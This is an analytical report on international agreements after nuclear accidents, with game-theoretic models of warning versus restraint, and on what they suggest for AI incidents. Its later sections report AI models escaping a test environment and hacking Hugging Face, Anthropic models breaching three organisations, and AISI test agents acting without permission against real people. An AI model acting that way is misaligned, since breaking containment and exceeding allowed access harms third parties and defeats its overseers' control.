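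Later in August the Russian weather service reported finding short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum in its samples. A running reactor produces these isotopes, but an ordinary isotope battery does not. American officials concluded that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

Other countries could have learned more from a network of stations built to detect secret nuclear tests. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs the network with the countries that host the stations. Two Russian stations that monitor airborne radioactivity, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August, and two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. The Russian operators reported communication problems, but four failures within days of a secret nuclear accident are hard to explain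 as coincidence. Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, which was a reasonable argument because the treaty has never come into force.

Foreign sensors still detected the blast itself, and Norwegian scientists soon measured a trace of radioactive iodine near the Russian border, though they could not prove where it came from. A government monitored by such a network can switch off the nearest stations but not those across the border, which may be too far away to detect a small release.

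### The observers at Zaporizhzhia

According to the IAEA's *Update 11* (2022), Ukraine told the agency that Russian forces had seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and that a projectile had set fire to a training building but no radioactive material had escaped. The IAEA has had its own staff at the plant since that September. All six reactors are now shut down, but the plant still needs electricity for cooling.

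The IAEA team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant can inspect damage, record the gunfire it hears and publish technical details. After drones hit a fire station that supports the plant, the team visited the next day and found damage to the building and several fire engines, according to Xinhua's *Drone attacks damage fire station backing Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, says IAEA chief* (2026). In August 2026 the IAEA reported that drones had hit the plant three times within a week and that radiation levels were stable, according to *IAEA*, a Norwegian wire story in Teknisk Ukeblad.

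The observers cannot see everything. The IAEA's *Update 227* (2024) mentions an air-raid alarm that restricted movement outside the buildings. For some facts the agency relies on the plant's Russian-controlled management, and it marks these "reportedly".

The IAEA also avoids assigning blame when it reports what was hit. *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (Katola, 2026) notes that the agency named no attacker, while Rosatom blamed Ukraine. The agency probably has little choice, since it needs both armies to let its staff through and hold their fire during repairs.

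The team also cannot protect the plant or itself. IAEA's *Update 222* (2024) records that after a series of drone attacks in 2024, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called for restraint and for respect for five principles he had proposed to protect the plant. That December, a drone badly damaged one of the agency's vehicles during a staff rotation. In IAEA's *Update 279*, Grossi still called the team's presence an "invaluable asset".

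The plant's power supply has become much less reliable. IAEA's *Update 333* recorded the twelfth complete loss of outside power in December 2025, almost four years into the war. Sixteen more followed in less than a year, the sixteenth on 25 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026), the main power line had been out of service since 24 March. The November failure cut the only other line.

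World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) shows how much the agency could publish about the next two days. Four of the 19 emergency generators started automatically, and staff later shut down two of them to save fuel. They also turned off the site's heating and the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, though they would have to restart the pumps from time to time as the water warmed up. The plant had enough diesel for more than ten days.

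The agency then arranged its ninth local ceasefire, which began on 5 December. Its observers watched the repairs, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). The plant's management said outside power returned that evening, as reported in New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026). In September, repairs during another ceasefire had ended an 18-day outage, and the agency had monitored the repairs and the mine clearance, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

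These ceasefires are a practical achievement well beyond passing on warnings. But the plant still depends on a single power line, and Hinderstein points out that attempts to end the occupation or set clear red lines around nuclear sites have failed.

At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Russia and Ukraine each want the world to know about damage they can blame on the other, so secrecy is not the main problem. Both sides make plenty of claims, and observers from the International Atomic Energy Agency are useful because they can check some of them. A notification treaty could not have provided these checks. The agency had to get its own people into the plant and keep them there.

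### Did the legal duty make a difference?

To show that the treaty made a government report an accident, historians would need one that the treaty covered, that other countries were unlikely to discover, and that the government would have preferred to hide. None of these cases fits. The Soviet Union reported K-219 before the treaty was in force, and Brazil had a strong interest in getting help. Japan had a duty to report, but other countries could already see the accident. In the two cases where Russia had most to hide, it could argue that it had no duty to notify other countries.

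Defenders of the system can fairly reply that these are the wrong cases to judge it by. People remember accidents that governments concealed or that caused great harm. If an official reports a minor leak to the IAEA within an hour and it turns out to be harmless, hardly any newspaper will cover it, so the duty to report could be working well in many such cases without leaving much public evidence. If the treaty did not apply to the ruthenium release or to Nyonoksa, Russia's silence did not break it, though critics would answer that the treaty is flawed because it allows such silence.

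The system also includes much routine work, which three IAEA lawyers describe in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency collection. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre takes warnings and requests for help around the clock. It deals with radiation emergencies whatever their cause, including some that the conventions do not strictly cover. Since 1989 a manual has set out how countries should report and ask for help. Since 2000 the IAEA has run a network of national experts and equipment that can be sent abroad quickly, which meets much of the need Brazil identified after Goiânia.

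In 2001 officials from the national contact points began meeting every two years. The agency also tests the arrangements with exercises. In May 2005 countries spent two days responding to an imaginary accident at the Cernavoda power station in Romania. They practised exchanging information and informing the public in the first hours, which is when Soviet officials had failed most badly.

Such exercises can reveal a wrong telephone number or a confusing form, and fixing these could save hours in a real emergency. They can't test whether a government will report an accident when it would rather not, because every country in the exercise has already agreed to take part.

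## Did cooperation succeed because it asked for little?

By their own account, governments have mostly kept the agreements they made after Chernobyl. In 2005 the members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety concluded that every country present was meeting its requirements. Compliance alone does not show that the agreements changed what governments did, because they may have promised only what they already planned to do.

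### Easy promises

The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument about treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). They measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, so they suggest comparing its terms with what states were doing when they signed it, or with the trend up to then. They admit that both estimates are crude.

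"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" uses an imaginary school board member to explain why compliance can mislead. She wants to know whether cutting the music budget has done any harm, so she attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, and she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that orchestras with less time to rehearse may choose easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

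The superpowers' early arms agreements asked for little. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles. The United States was not building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II, in 1979, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues accept that the INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons asked for more. But they hesitate to count these treaties, because the Soviet system that would have kept building missiles had disappeared by the time they wrote. This doubt is reasonable for START, which the two governments signed five months before the Soviet Union broke up, but weaker for the INF Treaty, which they signed four years before the breakup.

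Deep agreements are harder to keep because they make cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues show this with a model of two countries that each charge a tariff of 100%. If the countries agree to cut their tariffs by 5%, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend the deal for two rounds. But as the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Even when each country threatens never to cooperate again if the other cheats, they can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

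### Can a weak treaty grow stronger?

Downs and colleagues were arguing mainly against *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), which argues that punishment has little to do with why states keep treaties. *On Compliance* says that governments usually mean to comply, and that when they fail, it is often because the wording is unclear, they lack money or trained staff, or the change takes time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported how much of these chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help, so punishing them would have achieved little.

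Chayes and Chayes had also considered the complaint that treaties require too little. They agreed that negotiators often settle for a vaguer text when they doubt that everyone will comply with a strict one. But they thought such a text could be "the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". Their best example is the ozone layer. In 1985 governments agreed only to cooperate on research and share information. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 to stop using them by the same date. The 1979 treaty on air pollution, which Chernobyl's neighbours might have invoked, also began with a general promise to cooperate. Limits on sulphur followed in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

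Downs and colleagues read the ozone case differently. They cite economists who found that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and they point out that most of the cuts came before governments ratified it. That timing doesn't prove the cuts would have happened without the treaty, since companies may cut early because they expect one.

The argument about enforcement is more convincing. When governments lowered trade barriers further in the 1990s, they also made it much easier to punish a country that broke the rules. Under the old system, the accused country could veto its own punishment, and members had authorised sanctions only once. Members of the European Community similarly gave their court more power as they took on deeper commitments.

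From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive, but almost every owner installed them, because a port could detain a ship without the right certificate and each day of detention cost about $20,000. Inspectors could check just as easily whether a reactor has a full containment, but a reactor stays in its own country, where other governments can't detain it.

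Governments started with weak agreements on nuclear safety, as Chayes and Chayes recommended. The ozone agreements went from research to a complete ban in five years, but the nuclear safety agreements stalled after the conventions of 1986 and 1994. Governments weakened the plan for compulsory reviews in 2011 and rejected the Swiss amendment in 2015. The clearest exception is the European Union, which adopted binding rules on upgrading old reactors and has a court that can enforce them. This record fits the theory of Downs and colleagues better than that of Chayes and Chayes, who could fairly answer that some treaties, such as those on human rights, took decades to affect what governments did.

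### Why telling is easier than giving something up

A simple model shows why governments find it easier to exchange warnings than to limit what they do. Suppose that two states each occasionally have nuclear accidents. Telling the other state about an accident harms the state that reports it by c, through embarrassment and lost exports, and benefits the other state by b, because that state can protect its people. Let c be 1 and b be 4. All numbers in these examples are illustrative.

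If the two states warn each other, each gains 3 in every round. But a state that receives warnings and gives none gains 4, because it avoids the loss of 1 from giving them. If the states meet only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, though both would do better if both gave warnings than if both stayed silent.

They can escape the dilemma if they expect to meet again. Suppose each state keeps telling as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other ever hides an accident. Let w be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. If w is 1, the next round matters just as much, and if w is 0 it doesn't matter at all. A state that always tells gets b − c in every round, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − w). A state that hides an accident gets b once and nothing afterwards. Telling is therefore at least as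 good when

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

If each state loses c = 1 by cooperating and the other gains b = 4, the weight on the next round has to be at least 1/4. If the states instead agree to give up something useful, so that each loses 3 while the other still gains 4, the weight has to be at least 3/4.

The more demanding agreement, on restraint, also needs a longer punishment. If w is 0.9, a state that hides an accident saves 1 but loses the equivalent of 2.7 when the other state responds by staying silent for one round, so the threat of one silent round is enough to deter it. A state that breaks the agreement on restraint gains 3, and the other would have to retaliate for four rounds to leave it worse off.

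Time matters too, because a state can't respond to cheating that it hasn't noticed. Suppose governments discount the future by 5% a year, the rate Downs and colleagues use for each round of their tariff model. If 25 years pass between rounds, as they did between Chernobyl and Fukushima, the weight on the next round is about 0.28, which is just enough to sustain telling. For restraint, a round lasts until the other side discovers the cheating and responds. If a state could cheat in secret for more than about five and a half years, the weight would fall below the required 3/4 and the state would cheat. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, notes that this kind of model has dominated the study of international institutions since the mid-1980s. Scholars who use it think institutions help mainly by providing information about who is complying.

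Restraint isn't always harder to sustain than reporting accidents. If a state lost 3 by giving something up and the other state gained 12, the required weight would again be 1/4. The model also doesn't show that governments reported accidents because they feared others would stay silent in return. Sweden, for example, would hardly have hidden an accident of its own to punish the Soviet Union.

### When racing would hurt both sides

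The second example adds damage that neither state can escape. Two states can each restrain a dangerous activity or race ahead with it. Restraint again lowers a state's own payoff by 3 and raises its rival's by 4. But if either state races, both suffer expected damage d, which is no larger if both race.

| What happens | Payoff to a state | If d = 2 | If d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | b − c | 1 | 1 |
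| It races and its rival restrains | b − d | 2 | 0 |
| It restrains and its rival races | −c − d | −5 | −7 |
| Both race | −d | −2 | −4 |

When d is 2, racing is better whatever the rival does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. When d is 4, a state does better by holding back if its rival holds back, because it gets 1 instead of 0. But if the rival races, the damage happens anyway, and a state that holds back gives up 3 without preventing it. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

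A state that holds back always gives up c, but its restraint prevents the damage d only if its rival holds back too. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth it when p × d is at least c, or p ≥ c/d. With c = 3 and d = 4, a state has to think there is at least a 3/4 chance that its rival will hold back.

An accident can change how much damage, d, governments expect from racing. If it raises their estimate from 2 to 4, restraint becomes possible, but a state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60% will still race. If it raises their estimate to 6, each state needs to be only 50% confident that the other will show restraint. A bad enough accident therefore reduces the confidence a state needs, but gives it no new reason to trust its rival.

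Each state also has to know what the other has learned. If the rival still thinks d is 2, it will race whatever happens. If a state sees only a 50% chance that its rival has changed its mind, it can be at most 50% confident that the rival will hold back, which is too little when d is 4. An accident can even reduce that confidence. Chernobyl showed other governments how much damage a reactor could do, but also that Soviet leaders would conceal a disaster.

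Confidence has to come from somewhere else, such as inspections or a record of kept promises. Chayes and Chayes describe a dispute over a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes see this as evidence that an agreement can survive a serious violation. But the United States had also tied progress on later arms agreements to the radar, which is a form of punishment.

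People who write about AI disagree about which of these two games describes a race to build it. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is an assurance game. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it. They warn readers to look only at the order of the numbers in payoff tables. The order shows which game the states are playing, but the 3/4 threshold depends on the actual numbers.

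*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes both possibilities in one model, where the outcome depends partly on how much states fear losing control of the AI. One state can also be ahead of the other. In some cases the leader would rather pause, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. If both fear the damage enough, each pauses whatever the other does. This can't happen in the simpler game, where one racer does as much harm as two.

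### Better means or different aims

Governments can learn from a disaster without changing their aims. The political scientist Joseph Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same aims, from complex learning, in which it reconsiders those aims.

Most of the technical response to Chernobyl was simple learning. The Soviet government still wanted nuclear electricity, so it modified its RBMKs instead of closing them. In the second game, such a repair reduces the damage, d. If the accident has raised both governments' estimate of d from 2 to 4, and the engineers' repair then brings that estimate back to 2, racing becomes the better choice again. That may be sensible if the repair works, but if the engineers are too optimistic, the governments go back to racing while the real damage is still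 4.

Italian voters went further and rejected nuclear power altogether. But a country can give something up without changing its aims. Lithuania, for example, closed its Ignalina nuclear plant so that it could join the European Union.

Two governments can also learn different lessons from the same crisis. *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (Khan and Jacobs, 2014) describes a military standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001 and 2002 that ended without a war. India concluded that a long mobilisation could force Pakistan to change its policies. Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation and its nuclear weapons had deterred India. Khan and Jacobs think both governments exaggerated. Each became more confident in its own strategy, although the crisis had been dangerous.

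### How deep were the measures after Chernobyl?

The table's estimates of depth compare each measure with what governments would probably have done without it. They are judgements, since nobody can check what would have happened.

| Measure | What would probably have happened without it | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | Most governments would have warned their neighbours; secretive ones might not have | Shallow for most, deeper for the Soviet Union |
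| Assistance Convention | States would have helped when they chose to, after more haggling over terms | Shallow |
| OSART and WANO reviews | Western plants would have had similar reviews; Soviet-designed plants would have had few foreign visitors | Shallow in the West, moderate in the East |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Most members would have kept much the same reactors and rules, with less reporting | Shallow |
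| Liability treaties after 1986 | Victims abroad would have had weaker claims and lower limits | Shallow compared with the damage at Chernobyl |
| Closures agreed by Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia | The reactors would have run for longer | Deep, in return for money or EU membership |
| Italy's closures | Not applicable, because Italy acted alone | None as cooperation, though a great deal of restraint |
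| Vienna Declaration of 2015 | Governments would have made much the same improvements | Shallow |
| INF Treaty | The superpowers would have kept their missiles for longer | Deep, but Chernobyl had little to do with it |

The measures that almost every nuclear country accepted are mostly shallow, which supports Downs and colleagues. But the same treaty can be deeper for one member than for another. Sweden gave up nothing by promising to report accidents, but the promise required a change from the Soviet Union, which had kept the Kyshtym explosion secret for decades.

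A shallow agreement can still be worth having. In the first example, each state ends up with a gain of 3 per round from telling, but only 1 from the more demanding agreement on restraint. Similarly, a prompt warning about contaminated milk requires very little of a government and can prevent many thyroid cancers.

The deep measures on reactors were also easier than they look, because unsafe reactors gave no state an advantage over its rivals. The Soviet Union got electricity from its RBMKs and had saved money by building them without full containments, but this did not put the United States, with its safer plants, at a disadvantage. Italy could close its reactors without worrying about whether France would do the same. Neither the United States nor Italy was in the position of a state in the second game, which loses if it holds back while its rival races.

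A reactor's owner paid for its safety, and the neighbours shared the benefit. Denmark had no nuclear power station that it could offer to close in return for the closure of Barsebäck. A country in that position gains little by threatening to stop cooperating, but it can offer money, as Western governments did in Ukraine. Missiles, unlike reactors, gave each superpower an advantage over the other, and neither would disarm without the right to inspect the other's disarmament.

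## How far would an AI accident resemble Chernobyl?

Some people who compare AI with Chernobyl expect that an AI disaster would push governments into regulating the technology, while others fear it would turn the public against AI altogether.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in early 2026 that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could jolt world leaders into acting on AI, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. He also said the head of an AI company had told him privately that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. This remark is second-hand, and Russell did not name the person. At a conference in Singapore, he warned that after such a disaster the public would go further than regulators and say "shut it down", and that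 the trillions of dollars invested in AI would be wasted, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*.

In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*). He imagined an AI-powered attack on the electricity supply that would bring down power grids or the financial system for a long time. He thought the world could recover from such an attack, and that it might make leaders pay attention.

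CNAS, the American research centre that warned in 2025 of "AI's Chernobyl moment", feared that a large AI accident would turn Americans against AI, as they had turned against nuclear power, and leave the United States behind its competitors. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power. By 1984, five years after Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds opposed it. But a public backlash in one country need not lead to cooperation between countries, as Italy's exit from nuclear power showed.

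AI companies are preparing for a public backlash. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately considered what might happen after a catastrophe, which would most likely be a cyberattack. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

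### Objections to the comparison

Some critics reject nuclear models for AI altogether. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces. AI is mostly software with many uses, so they think IAEA-style verification would fail. They also wrote that many fears of an AI catastrophe were hypothetical.

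The point about verification is still serious, but recent events have undermined the other. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) called this a shift "from theory to reality". The damage appears to have been limited. The incident shows that an AI system can do harm its developer never intended, though not that AI could destroy civilisation.

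Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that governments can tell civil from military nuclear technology fairly easily, whereas the same AI model may serve both purposes. Private companies also lead AI development, with 51 notable models in 2023 compared with two from governments.

Both articles are mainly about controlling AI the way governments control nuclear weapons. A treaty on accident warnings would not require anyone to keep track of the world's software, so many of these objections may not apply to it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know why a successful nuclear policy is unlikely to work for AI.

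### Noticing the accident and finding the cause

In 1986 Swedish experts could infer most of what had happened at Chernobyl from the fallout that reached Sweden. AI accidents leave no evidence so easy to interpret. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the victim of the OpenAI incident. It reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it on 11 July. According to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

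The victim had noticed the attack and recognised that an AI was behind it, but the public learned whose AI it was from the developer. Even the developer may not know about an attack at first. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI failed to notice the hack while it went on for days. Anthropic found that its models had hacked into three organisations as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, but this came to light only in late July. Detecting an accident from outside is harder than it was in 1986, and a government that relies on doing so may not learn of one for a long time.

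After an AI accident, the developer may have a better record of what happened than anyone could recover from a burnt-out reactor, because computers can log what an AI system does. But outsiders would need access to the logs, and people can interpret the same events differently. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) disputes that the main lesson of the Hugging Face breach is that AI "went rogue". She thinks self-serving hype is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

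Governments adopted the two conventions in September 1986, when the accepted account of Chernobyl put far too much blame on the operators. To agree on a treaty about warnings, they only needed to know where the radioactive material had come from. The cause matters much more when governments are considering whether to restrict a technology. A country can retrain operators, but it may have to close every plant of the same type if the reactor was at fault, so it has a reason to blame the operators. An AI company would have a similar interest in blaming a careless user or a badly designed test instead of its model.

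It can even be hard to say where an AI accident happened. Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations, in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, he also used Claude Code, an American tool, to look for places to sell the data. The Early Notification Convention requires the state responsible for the reactor to give the warning. An equivalent rule for AI would have to specify whether this duty falls on the country of the user, the developer or the computers that ran the model, which could be three different countries.

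### Harm in other countries

Fallout from one reactor at Chernobyl forced people across Europe to throw away milk, which gave their governments a common grievance. An AI accident could spread further, since distance offers no protection on the internet. Its cause would also be harder to identify. For example, a bank customer whose account is empty can't tell whether an AI, a criminal or an ordinary software fault emptied it.

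A long blackout of the kind Hinton imagines would be visible to everyone. If it hit several countries and investigators traced it to one AI system, it would come close to Chernobyl in this respect. The Hugging Face incident did not, because both the models and the victim were American. But Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence. The two countries' companies already use each other's tools, so each has some practical interest in knowing when those tools fail.

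### A voluntary disclosure in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident a week after OpenAI's announcement. On 28 July its security team found that AI agents in a test had acted without permission against real people and organisations. The institute stopped the test within about an hour and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

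AISI informed GitHub, the software platform on which the agents had acted, before telling the public, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted. In its *Incident Report*, AISI says it found no resulting harm and plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI said it was disclosing the incident so that others could learn from it, and cited no legal duty to do so.

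This was far more open than anything the Soviet government did in the first week after the accident. But openness was easy here, because finding dangerous behaviour is AISI's job, the models belonged to American companies, and nobody had been hurt. A company whose product had shut down a hospital would have much more to lose by disclosing it.

People may also disbelieve a voluntary disclosure, so even a true one may do little good if outsiders can't check it. OpenAI and Anthropic revealed their own incidents days before AISI did, and some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. American intelligence analysts had been just as wrong to dismiss the Soviet figure of two deaths.

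### Companies hold the facts

In 1986 the Soviet state owned the reactor, employed its staff and controlled the press, so a treaty that bound the state could in principle cover everyone who knew what had happened. With AI, private companies hold most of the information, and a government can't warn other countries about an accident if nobody has told it about one.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in 2024 that it can be very hard to understand from Washington what AI companies are doing. In Fortune (2026), she argues that other industries have dealt with this problem. Large banks have government examiners working in their offices, and companies in several industries must report incidents so that their competitors can learn from them too.

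The Soviet state owned its reactors, yet the ministry that had developed the RBMK hid the design's faults from operators and party leaders. AI companies may find it harder to keep such faults secret, because their employees can speak to journalists and their victims have their own records. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an appeal for Washington's help in pacing the AI race. Soviet reactor engineers could not have made such an appeal in April 1986.

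A company has commercial reasons to keep quiet about an accident that a ministry does not. OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington in the week after the company disclosed the Hugging Face hack, pressing for a quick release of its latest model, according to Axios. A more damaging accident could have delayed or stopped that release.

### A shared agency and a draft to sign

The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA when the reactor exploded. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international relations, argues that governments probably could not have agreed on two conventions within five months without the agency. Western states might have distrusted a conference called by the Soviet Union, and vetoes could have blocked action in the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union was not a member of the OECD. The IAEA had both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Western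 and Soviet blocs already trusted it.

No such agency exists for AI. Afina and Lewis suggested expanding an existing body such as the International Telecommunication Union, to which both China and the United States belong. The union has experience with technical standards, but it has never had to explain why an AI system failed. China has been building a governance body that Hajdari describes as a rival. After an accident, two competing bodies could be worse than none if each government insisted on reporting to the one it favored.

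At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI risks and benefits in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House wrote "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In their sentences on the channel, neither government defines an incident or promises to report one.

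A hotline had connected Washington and Moscow since 1963, but it did not prevent Moscow's silence after Chernobyl, because a channel is useful only once somebody decides to speak. The hotline also had no staff who could write a treaty, and the new channel has none either.

Treaty drafts for AI accidents are less advanced than those for nuclear accidents were at the time of Chernobyl, when the IAEA already had guidelines to adapt. For AI, there are proposals, which the next section covers, and unofficial talks between Chinese and American specialists. Those talks have covered loss of control over AI, shared terminology and ways to build confidence, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Agreeing on terms in advance would save time in treaty negotiations, since negotiators in 1986 were unable to agree on what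 "radiological safety significance" meant.

Companies may be better prepared than diplomats to draft the rules that follow an AI accident. Curi reports that executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the policies that American leaders will turn to after a catastrophe. If AI companies supply the drafts, as emergency planners did in 1986, the rules may well cover how to report an accident but barely address which systems are too dangerous to build.

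### Danger that comes with an advantage

The largest difference from 1986 is that unsafe reactors gave the Soviet Union no lead over other countries, whereas companies and governments think faster AI development will give them one. An American company that delays a model to make it safer may fall behind a rival that does not, much as either superpower risked falling behind if it alone limited its nuclear missiles.

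Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reports that Hinton doubts Anthropic's argument that it should keep developing AI in case China gets there first. Hinton would slow everything down. Hajdari saw no sign in July that the Chinese government wanted to slow down. CNAS described an accident as dangerous partly because the United States might fall behind its competitors. A government with that worry could respond to its own accident by fixing the immediate fault and then hurrying to catch up.

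Another reason for caution comes from a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes. In the model, investing in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. The danger is greatest when the competitors are closely matched.

Restraint is also harder to carry out with AI. Ukraine could shut down the last Chernobyl reactor, but nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. The company planners in Curi's report expect this and the economy's dependence on building data centres to frustrate any attempt in Congress to shut AI down.

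The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research centre in Washington, thinks that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided". A Shanghai laboratory has developed its own tests for these risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's. The endowment recommends narrow talks about these risks and considers a grand bargain to end the competition neither realistic nor desirable.

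In the 1980s, governments that agreed on little else could still discuss nuclear accidents. But sharing safety methods can reveal secrets. Hatz cites research by Ding on nuclear safety cooperation between the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, and China, which found that the more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other.

### Five conditions for an agreement

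The Option Space used past disasters to ask when a "warning shot", meaning an event that makes a future danger seem real, leads to an international agreement. It found that agreement was more likely if five conditions were already in place:

- An established institution can bring countries together and draft a treaty.
- The evidence of what caused the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments have political reasons to cooperate that outweigh their rivalry.
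- Technical or policy solutions are ready for use.

The study draws on the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that major policy change becomes possible when, at the same time, a problem is undeniable, a solution is ready and the politics are favourable. Somebody then has to act before the opportunity passes.

| Event | What the study thinks was missing | International result |
|---|---|---|
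| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Harm abroad, and political reasons to cooperate | Voluntary reviews, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Nothing important | Two conventions within five months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Nothing important | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| COVID-19 | An agreed origin, and political alignment | A treaty after more than three years of talks, without the United States or any enforcement |

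The Option Space chose cases that were well documented, had a clear beginning and end, and often came up in discussions of AI. It also chose cases that varied in how much cooperation followed. These criteria are sensible, but the paper appears to have drawn its conditions from the same cases it then used as evidence for them. Events that nobody remembers as warnings were unlikely to be chosen.

Four cases can't show which conditions matter most. Five conditions that may each be present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and Chernobyl and the ozone hole both had all five. The cases also aren't independent, because Three Mile Island led to the IAEA guidelines that helped make a solution ready for Chernobyl. The study acknowledges that its conditions overlap and calls them "a rough map", not a predictive model.

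Even a small sample can disprove a general claim. COVID-19 killed millions of people in almost every country and produced only a weak treaty, so a terrible disaster is not enough for strong cooperation. Governments agreed on that treaty despite disputing where the virus came from, so they can reach some agreement without clear attribution. Fukushima, which the study mentions only briefly, had an obvious source, an established agency and several ready proposals, but governments adopted only a voluntary plan.

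The study counts agreements without measuring how much they required. By that standard, the 1986 conventions look as successful as the Montreal Protocol, which required far more. The study's account of the ozone case suggests one reason the Protocol could require more. DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, so it stopped opposing regulation and began to support it. Nobody yet has a substitute for frontier AI that is both as useful and reliably safe. CNAS wrote in 2026 that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to control it.

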